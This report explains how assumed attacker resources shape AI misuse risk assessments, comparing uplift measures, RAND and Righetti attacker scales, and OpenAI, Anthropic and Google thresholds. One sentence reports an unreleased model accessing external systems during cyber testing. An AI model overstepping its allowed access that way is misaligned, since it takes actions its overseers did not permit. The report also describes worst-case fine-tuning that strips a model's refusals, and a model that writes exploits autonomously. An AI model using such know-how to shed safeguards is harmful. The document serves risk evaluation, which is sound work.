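# Worst-Case and Typical Attackers in AI Misuse Risk Assessment: How Assumed Resources Change Capability Thresholds

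## Attacker profiles, uplift and capability thresholds

Misuse risk assessment estimates how much an AI system could help people who want to cause serious harm. Developers do most of this work before they release a model, and they concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs and sometimes whether to release it to the public. Because a person or group carries out the attack with the AI system's help, every assessment has to assume something about the attacker. This assumption, called the *attacker profile*, covers the attacker's money, skill, time, equipment and number of people.

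Two attacker profiles recur in the debate. The *well-resourced attacker*, the worst case, has ample money, expertise and time. The *ordinary attacker*, the typical case, has the modest means of most would-be attackers. The choice of profile affects both how achievable an attack looks and how much the AI system seems to add. An attack looks achievable for a trained team with good equipment and two years, but the AI system seems to add little because the team could nearly have managed without it. The system seems to add a great deal for someone with a laptop, a few thousand dollars and a free month, although most such attacks would still fail.

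Many assessments don't state the attacker's profile. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, read the safety policies of twelve AI developers, which ranged from specifying an attacker's education, budget and deadline to using only a label such as "well-resourced" or describing no attacker at all. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run a test. A scoring rule can also contain an unstated assumption about the attacker. Some tests count a task as solved if any of 100 attempts works, while others allow only five, and Zhang asks which better matches the time and money a real attacker could sustain.

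### Baseline, uplift and risk

The *baseline* is what the attacker could achieve without the AI system under assessment. It normally includes search engines, textbooks and hired help, and may include older AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of risk models led by the research organisation SaferAI. In its baseline, attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve the easiest task in the tests the models rely on. A developer who compares a new model with last year's model uses a higher baseline and will generally report a smaller effect for the same system.

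*Uplift* is the change the AI system makes to the attacker's chance of success, speed or scale, compared with the baseline. Murray and colleagues distinguish three forms. Efficacy uplift raises the chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift raises the number of attacks, and target uplift brings larger or better-defended victims within reach. An AI system that drafts fraudulent emails twice as fast may double the damage without changing the chance that each email works.

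There are two ways to measure uplift in the chance of success. Let p₀ be the success rate without the AI system and p₁ the success rate with it.

- The *uplift ratio* is p₁ / p₀.
- The *absolute uplift* is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points.

These measures can rank the same attackers differently. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy institute GovAI, estimates what share of people could complete the laboratory part of a biological attack, now and with help from a hypothetical future AI system. The share rises from about 20% to 40% for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, from 1% to 11% for those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and from 0.1% to 1% for everybody else. Righetti calculates uplift ratios of 2, 11 and 10, and absolute uplifts of 20, 10 and 0.9 percentage points. The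 biologists gain most in percentage points, but the bachelor's graduates gain most as a ratio. Because the figures are judgements about a hypothetical system, they show how the measures behave but are not evidence of what AI does.

Researchers measure uplift with *uplift trials*, in which they give one group the AI system, give a similar group ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how the two groups perform. The participants, and the hours and equipment they receive, determine which attacker profile the trial represents. A trial on students who have one weekend is evidence about attackers like them, and Zhang warns that people often use trial results in decisions without knowing clearly where those results stop applying.

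Uplift alone does not show whether an attack is *feasible*, meaning that the attacker, with all help counted, has a real chance of completing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the difference with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and the ladder is everything the attacker can use to get there. Every attacker starts with some rungs. A state has laboratories and staff, an expert has training, and a novice has very little. AI adds rungs, but a novice can move up the ladder without getting any nearer to having a bomb. For example, AI may explain uranium enrichment well, but the novice still has no centrifuges.

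Feasibility for one attempt also differs from the chance that somebody, somewhere, succeeds. If an attack has a 1% chance of working and 100 people try it independently, the chance of at least one success is about 63% (author's arithmetic). This is why the number of attackers has to enter the calculation at some point. *Marginal risk* is the quantity that includes it: the expected harm with the AI system minus the expected harm without it, over all attackers. In the SaferAI models expected harm has four factors:

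expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can change any of the four. Uplift trials mostly bear on the chance of success.

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Most large developers have published safety policies containing if-then commitments, which require certain protections if tests show that a model has reached the level. Righetti's report gives an example for biology, in which a model crosses the threshold if it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points in a randomised trial, and if an expert panel also judges the attack plans it helps to write satisfactory. The first condition specifies an attacker (a graduate) and a measure (absolute uplift). If a threshold specifies neither,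 the tester has to choose them. Murray and colleagues make the more basic objection that capability thresholds never measure risk itself, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards they trigger are sufficient.

### Two scales of attackers

The most widely used scale for cyber operations has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed it for a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft.

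| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money but start with access |
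| OC4, standard operations of leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The levels are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. They describe operations rather than actors, since a state capable of OC5 work will often run something much cheaper. Murray and colleagues applied the scale to attackers by defining an OC3 actor as one whose most capable operations are at OC3. Their nine scenarios cover all five levels, from phishing at OC1 to espionage at OC5. They left out combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, so a judgement about feasibility shaped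 the models before anyone estimated uplift.

RAND's own scores show how much the assumed level matters. Drawing on expert interviews, RAND scored the feasibility of 38 methods of stealing a model at each level, and rated eight of them as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Each score is also a worst case within its level, because it applies to the actor who is best at that method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five levels to the theft of research ideas. Its experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because those methods depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

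For biology, Righetti has a different set of five tiers:

- Non-expert individuals: one to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, working from a basic set-up at home with $10,000 to $1 million.
- Highly skilled individuals: one to five people with relevant doctorates and possibly access to a university facility, also with $10,000 to $1 million.
- Somewhat capable groups: up to tens of people with relevant doctorates and a moderately sophisticated facility, with $1 million to $100 million.
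- Moderately capable groups: more people with doctorates, purpose-built facilities and plausibly a link to a state, with $10 million to $1 billion.
- Highly capable groups: a world-class team with the best facilities and probably a link to a state, with more than $100 million and up to $10 billion.

The two lowest tiers have identical budgets and differ in training and access, and the budgets of the upper three overlap, so money alone does not determine an attacker's tier. Righetti uses the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as a reference point for the somewhat capable groups, citing an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The reference point for the tier above is South Africa's state programme, which cost an estimated $30 million.

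The two scales do not match each other either. A $500,000 budget corresponds to a team of ten professional hackers on RAND's scale but could correspond to one amateur at home on Righetti's. "Well-resourced" therefore means little in an assessment without a stated field and scale.

Righetti's risk model covers only individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. One reason is that these attackers are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. Righetti notes that the estimate is better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk, since it leaves out any help AI might give stronger groups.

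### A ten-step example

A hypothetical example, constructed for this report, shows how profile and measure interact. An attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An AI system removes 40% of the failures at each step, for every attacker. For an attacker with a 0.5 chance of success at each step, the system raises that chance to 0.7. The chance of completing the whole attack is the per-step chance raised to the tenth power.

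| Success per step, without → with AI | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 29 | 2.7 points |
| 0.8 → 0.88 | 10.7% | 27.9% | 2.6 | 17 points |
| 0.95 → 0.97 | 60% | 74% | 1.2 | 14 points |
| 0.99 → 0.994 | 90% | 94% | 1.04 | 4 points |

Suppose one regulator requires stronger safeguards when AI makes success five times as likely, and another when AI adds ten percentage points. The first would act only if the assessment assumed the weakest attacker, who still fails 97 times in 100, and the second only if it assumed one of the two middle attackers. Neither would act if it assumed the strongest attacker, who is by far the most likely to do damage but gets hardly any help from the AI system. All four rows describe the same AI system, so whether a regulator acts depends on the attacker profile and the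 measure of uplift.

The pattern in the four rows also holds more generally. With these assumptions, the uplift ratio exceeds five for any attacker whose per-step success is below about 0.70. The absolute uplift exceeds ten points between about 0.69 and 0.97 and peaks at just under 20 points near 0.87. The two rules therefore pick out almost entirely separate groups of attackers.

Murray and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of the steps together. They take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, and assume that an attacker must succeed at every tactic in the scenario. Their experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, so the steps need not be independent. They call this a first-order approximation because it ignores partial success and does not allow for steps that help an attack but aren't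 essential.

When an attacker can try several routes through a step, their models use the rule P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If the weakest attacker in the example has two independent routes through every step, each with a success rate of 0.5 without AI, then success per step is 0.75 without AI and 0.91 with it. The whole attack's chance of success rises from 5.6% to 39%, an uplift ratio of 7 and an absolute uplift of 33 points (author's arithmetic), and this attacker now triggers both rules. The flat 40% is also a simplification. Real systems may help beginners more than experts, or the reverse, and only trials can settle which.

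### Handling uncertain inputs

In a real assessment nobody knows the per-step figures exactly, and modellers have two standard tools for handling this uncertainty. One is *sensitivity analysis*, which changes a model's inputs to see how much its result changes. In the ten-step example, halving the AI system's help, so that it removes 20% of failures instead of 40%, lowers the weakest attacker's uplift ratio from 29 to 6. Keeping the help at 40% but raising the attacker's own per-step success from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 2.6. Only the second change brings the ratio below the "five times" rule's threshold, so a modeller who tested only assumptions about the AI system would miss the input that mattered more.

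A *Monte Carlo simulation* varies all the uncertain inputs at once. The modeller assigns probabilities to a range of values for each input. A computer then draws one random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the truth lay between those two, then fitted a curve to the answers. In each run they drew every input from the same expert, which preserves any tendency that expert has to guess high or low throughout.

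The ranges can be very wide. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker without AI help at 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. But an interval reflects only the inputs the modeller allowed to vary. Righetti's interval doesn't cover larger groups, because Righetti chose to model a lone attacker before running the simulation.

### Three views on which attacker to assume

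Some researchers and developers would assume a well-resourced attacker, because a test that assumes a weaker one cannot rule out the worst outcomes. Others would assume an ordinary attacker, because most would-be attackers have modest means and AI may make the biggest difference to what they can achieve. Still others would model the whole range of attackers, estimating how many there are at each level of resources, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do, and then adding up the marginal risk.

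## Which attackers company and public thresholds name

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a threshold for biological and chemical weapons that concerns people with little training, and a higher one that concerns experts or funded teams. Google names one attacker for these weapons, with low to medium resources. Neither OpenAI nor Google names an attacker for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold.

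The company thresholds below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline | Money, time, equipment | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | "Meaningful" help that enables the novice to create a known threat |
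| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Expert, or no skilled person at all | Not stated | Not stated | The expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the AI does the work itself |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale operations |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Not stated | "Significantly" helps |
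| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Well-resourced team" | Best AI models of 2023 | Millions of dollars; time and equipment not stated | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, cyber | None named | No generative AI | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

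None of these thresholds sets a minimum uplift, either as a ratio or in absolute terms. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant", as well as who receives it.

### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

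In its High threshold for biology and chemistry, OpenAI defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is closer to the science graduates in Righetti's estimates than to the general public. Righetti judged that graduates were about ten times as likely as people without a relevant degree to complete the laboratory part of an attack, so a trial on the general public would test a weaker attacker than OpenAI's novice.

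*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also points out that OpenAI does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a weapon. In Righetti's hypothetical case, 11% of graduates could complete the laboratory work with AI. That would cross the threshold if one novice in ten is enough, but would fall far short if most novices have to succeed.

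OpenAI defines the baseline more exactly, as unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Fixing the year helps OpenAI detect a large uplift that builds up through small improvements, which it could miss if it compared each model only with the previous one.

At the Critical level, the attacker is an expert who could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model also reaches this level if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory tools, in which case the attacker's skill hardly matters.

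OpenAI (2023) divided attackers differently in the first version of its framework. Its High level covered both an expert who develops a new threat and a person with basic training who creates a known one. Its Medium level covered experts who get better at creating known threats. OpenAI removed the Medium level in 2025, so help that only makes experts better at creating known threats no longer has its own level. It also moved the expert who develops a new threat to Critical.

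OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks specifies the task and the target but not the attacker. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The attacker could be an amateur (OC1 on RAND's scale) or a member of a criminal syndicate (OC3). The attacker's skill matters less if the automation is complete, but a model that still needs occasional expert correction might reach the threshold when tested with a professional operator and not when tested with an amateur.

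eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

### Anthropic's graduates and funded teams

Anthropic's lower threshold covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This attacker resembles the novice in OpenAI's threshold, who only has to create the threat. Having to deploy the weapon as well gives Anthropic's attacker more steps at which to fail.

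The attacker in Anthropic's threshold has been the same since at least October 2024. Anthropic justified the threshold then by saying that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this sort of damage, as recorded in the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. This argument is about the number of attackers, so it can hold even if each of them would probably fail.

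The 2024 threshold included radiological and nuclear weapons, but the 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more than work on radiological and nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is access to materials.

The same report describes the attackers as having "relatively modest resources" but gives no budget. It does give a level of concern for uplift in a trial of attack planning, which Anthropic uses as evidence for this threshold. That level is a ratio of 2.8, calculated from graded plans instead of completed attacks. Because no plan can score more than 100%, a group can reach that ratio only if it would score below about 36% without AI (author's arithmetic). A team that already scores 50% could at most double its score. The ratio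 therefore suits a threshold about people with basic backgrounds but would be useless for experts.

Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to judge real danger from such results, and the first reason it lists is uncertainty about attackers' characteristics and skill. It has responded cautiously, and in August 2026 it was acting as though its models could significantly help relevant attackers create, obtain or deploy chemical or biological weapons, according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull.

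Anthropic has described the attacker in its upper threshold in three ways since March 2025:

- In March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs".
- In February 2026, in version 3.0, Anthropic gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the attacker. The weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19.
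- In May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic changed the attacker to a "well-resourced team". With the model's help, this team could design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require it to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. The damage had to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic's description of the attacker changed from "moderately" to "well" resourced, but the attacker did not necessarily become stronger. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international universities. This team is probably in the third of Righetti's five tiers, below the groups that plausibly have a link to a state. Anthropic says it means teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Its well-resourced team is therefore much weaker than RAND's worst case, OC5.

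Anthropic said it made the May change because the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the threshold has become narrower, because it now covers only AI help that substitutes for scarce expertise.

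Mowshowitz is right about the kind of help. Suppose a model halves the time and cost of a team's project, but the team still needs its leading specialist. Evaluators could have counted that as significant help under the February wording, but it would not meet the May definition. However, the May definition lowers the required level of damage, so a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 now counts and previously did not. Whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach overall depends on which of these limits a model meets first.

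The attackers Anthropic's safeguards should stop may also differ from the attacker named in its threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic wants developers to make a convincing case that neither use nor theft of a model would greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by one person or a small team. For novel weapons, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably. Anthropic expects this to require security against theft at roughly RAND's fourth level. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the case should also cover users "backed by top-tier states". Since February 2026 these have been recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't, because it thinks a developer who paused while others continued could leave the world less safe.

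The number of attackers also affected an earlier decision about safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk.

### Google's low to medium resources

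Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors", though Google does not define "low" or "medium". A model reaches the threshold if, in Google's reference scenarios, its help to these actors causes additional expected harm at a severe scale.

Google gives an indirect clue when it explains how well developers should protect such a model from theft. It writes that the actors likely to gain most are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat "at the level of OC3 groups". OC3 is the level of cybercrime syndicates on RAND's scale, so Google seems to have weaker attackers in mind. But the scale describes hacking operations, and a group with a good laboratory and several million dollars could still be unable to break into Google.

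The attackers named in Google's thresholds have also changed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had separate biological thresholds for a non-expert who develops known threats and an expert, with a doctorate or above, who develops new ones, and a cyber threshold for an amateur who carries out severe attacks. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, replaced the two biological attackers with one "low-resourced actor". It also replaced the amateur cyberattacker with a threshold based on whether AI reduces the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

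The current version no longer includes the expert tier or the factor of ten. Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision was meant to sharpen the definitions and identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance, but the cyberattack threshold is now less specific about uplift. An evaluator could have tried to measure a tenfold saving. The new threshold instead refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which depends on the number of attackers, their targets and the damage they do, and Google gives no figures for any of these.

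"Additional expected harm" is nonetheless close to the definition of marginal risk. Measuring it across all attackers would require the kind of calculation that the third view recommends. But for biological and other unconventional weapons, Google counts only attackers with low or medium resources, so a model that helped only a state programme would not reach the threshold, however much harm it added.

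In April 2026 Google added a lower level for the same weapons, which a model reaches when it creates a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Both levels concern low to medium resourced actors, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. Google's two levels therefore differ in how much harm the same type of attacker could cause, while OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish between two types of attacker.

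Google may also use a different baseline for the release decision than for the threshold. The threshold compares the model with a world without generative AI. When Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse such models and whether another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own adds less risk. So a model can give ordinary attackers a large uplift over 2021 tools and still seem to add little to what competitors' models already offer.

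Anthropic allows a similar comparison. However, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already impose much of the risk. Anthropic calls this a "marginal risk analysis", although the baseline is a world with other companies' AI, not one without any help from the system.

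### Official guidance and law

Public authorities have mostly left the choice of attacker to developers. In its January 2025 draft guidance on managing misuse risk (AI 800-1), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, but it does not prescribe a standard attacker budget or skill level.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers models that significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increase the impact those actors can achieve. Lower barriers matter most for ordinary attackers, while greater impact can come from a well-resourced attacker who could already have managed a smaller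 attack. The Code describes cyberattack risk in the same two ways, and it doesn't set an amount of uplift for either kind of risk.

Under the Code, developers' tests should also match how much attackers could realistically get out of a model. This limits worst-case assumptions, since some attackers will not know how to make a model perform at its best. But developers still have to decide which attackers are realistic.

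California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, specifies the quality of the help a model gives but not who receives it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Expert-level help may be new to a student and add almost nothing to what a professor knows, but the definition distinguishes between them only through the requirement that the model materially contribute to the harm.

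SB 53 also has a partial baseline, because it excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A textbook counts towards the baseline even if a novice could not have found the right page or understood it. For cyberattacks, the law covers conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, so the attacker's own hacking skill again matters little.

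Developers may apply these legal definitions alongside their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, overlaps with its *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate documents. A model could therefore face different tests for biological weapons under a company's policy and under the law.

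### Separate tiers and missing budgets

OpenAI and Anthropic each set thresholds for both an ordinary and a stronger attacker. Meta's February 2025 framework similarly separated attackers of low or moderate skill from highly skilled ones. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds also change the weapon, because they pair novices with known weapons and experts or funded teams with new ones. Neither company has a threshold specifically for a trained biologist who wants to make a known weapon.

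That omission could matter because, in Righetti's hypothetical estimates, biologists with a doctorate gained the most in percentage points. A model with that effect might miss the lower threshold because it helps novices too little, and it would also miss the upper one if it could not help design anything new.

Because the tiers do not specify budgets, evaluators must decide how difficult to make the test within each tier. Someone with a science degree and a "basic technical background" could have $10,000 and work at home, or have $1 million and two free years. Righetti's lowest tier alone includes both budgets. Anthropic gave participants in its planning trial two days, although it is concerned about projects that would take months. In some automated biology tests, it counts the best of five attempts. These choices determine part of the attacker's profile, although the policy does not mention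 them.

The ten-step example shows how much time and equipment can affect the result. Suppose two evaluators test the same model on graduates with the same degree. One allows a weekend and basic equipment, the other several months and a better laboratory. If the extra resources raise the graduates' own success at each step from 0.5 to 0.8, the uplift ratio falls from 29 to 2.6, as before. A limit of 2.8 would then require stronger safeguards after the first test but not the second, even though the second group is ten times as likely to complete the attack with the model's help (author's arithmetic).

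## The case for assuming a well-resourced attacker

Where policies don't specify the attacker's resources, supporters of the well-resourced profile want evaluators to assume generous ones. A developer has to guard against real attackers, whatever their resources. If the attacker in the test has fewer resources than a real one, the developer may conclude that an attack is impossible when the test attacker only lacked the resources to carry it out.

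### Hidden means and unequal mistakes

People who plan mass harm conceal what they have. Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries by 1995, when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The sect had tried to spread biological weapons in 1990 without the authorities noticing, as Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Later that year, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. In 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

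Even an accurate record of a group's spending can understate what it could afford. Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Righetti cites estimates that the group was worth between $500 million and $2 billion, so it spent at most 12% of its wealth on these weapons (author's arithmetic). Al-Qaeda, with an estimated income of $30 million a year, spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

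Because attackers are secretive, they could have fewer resources than assessors fear, as well as more. Supporters of worst-case assumptions therefore also argue that underestimating attackers is a much worse mistake than overestimating them. A developer that misses a capable attacker may release a model that contributes to a disaster, while one that overestimates attackers imposes safeguards that nobody needed. Suppose extra safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a harm of $100 billion. They are worth having if the chance of that harm exceeds 0.1% (author's arithmetic), so the developer needs only slight grounds for thinking that a capable attacker exists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum for the think tank CNAS (2011), compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

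The strength of this argument depends on how much the precaution costs. If the precaution is to withhold a model, the cost includes the value of the research and defensive work that people would have done with it. If that cost were $10 billion, the chance of the same harm would have to exceed 10% to justify withholding the model.

### Cheaper attacks and permanent releases

Attackers' means also grow over time, because equipment and computing get cheaper and AI can replace some hired expertise. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines Lab thinks systems like this could substantially reduce the time,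 cost and expertise that cyberattacks require. The trend is less clear in biology, where Righetti notes that technical advances may have made the laboratory work easier but many experts still consider it difficult.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond as attackers improve by monitoring how people use the model, adding safeguards or cutting off access. It can't do this with an *open-weight model*, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on how to release such models, describes them as having "no undo button" and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

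A decision to publish weights therefore has to account for attackers several years after release. If the price of the necessary computing halved every year, work that cost $1 million at release would cost about $31,000 five years later (author's arithmetic). An amateur could then afford work that initially required a well-resourced attacker.

### OpenAI's study of its own open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers had usually tested open-weight models as released, for example by measuring how often they refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests miss what a determined attacker would do, and set out to find the upper limit of misuse. They trained the larger model further to stop refusing and to be as capable as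 possible in biology and hacking.

The attacker they assumed has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to gather specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could would gain little from OpenAI's release, so the study's worst case is roughly the strongest attacker who would gain much from it. The computing budget alone exceeds RAND's $1 million total budget for an OC3 operation but is within the $10 million for OC4.

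Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get out of a closed model.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
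|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Level or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

The additional training substantially improved the model's biology results, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training made little difference in hacking, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. These tests took place eight months before Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, so the hacking result is evidence only about the models of 2025.

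How useful a model is for hacking depends on the attacker's situation. In one estimate, Wallace and colleagues calculated that the model would need about 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level challenges. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching published code for weaknesses in private, but Wallace and colleagues thought that needing so many tries would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

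OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level for either biology and chemistry or cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. They write that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

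The conclusion about the High level rests largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If the altered model is no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. But in biology it may have been only slightly below. The two models scored about the same on the SecureBio tests, and in July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

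Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have found the most the model could do, since a real attacker could have more data and better tools. But they had OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers with a similar budget could match. The comparison with rival models was also biased against OpenAI's model, because they altered only that model and so underestimated what an attacker could get from the others.

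Comparing each release with existing open-weight models can also let many small increases in risk build up unnoticed, a problem that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Later open-weight releases

Thinking Machines Lab did a similar study before it released Inkling, an open-weight model, in July 2026. It trained the model further to bring out its worst-case abilities, ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

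However, Thinking Machines Lab did not think it was enough to show that Inkling was no more capable than existing models. It also asked whether Inkling was easier to obtain, adapt or use in ways that would make harmful abilities more accessible. This question mainly concerns ordinary attackers, since a well-resourced one can cope with an inconvenient model.

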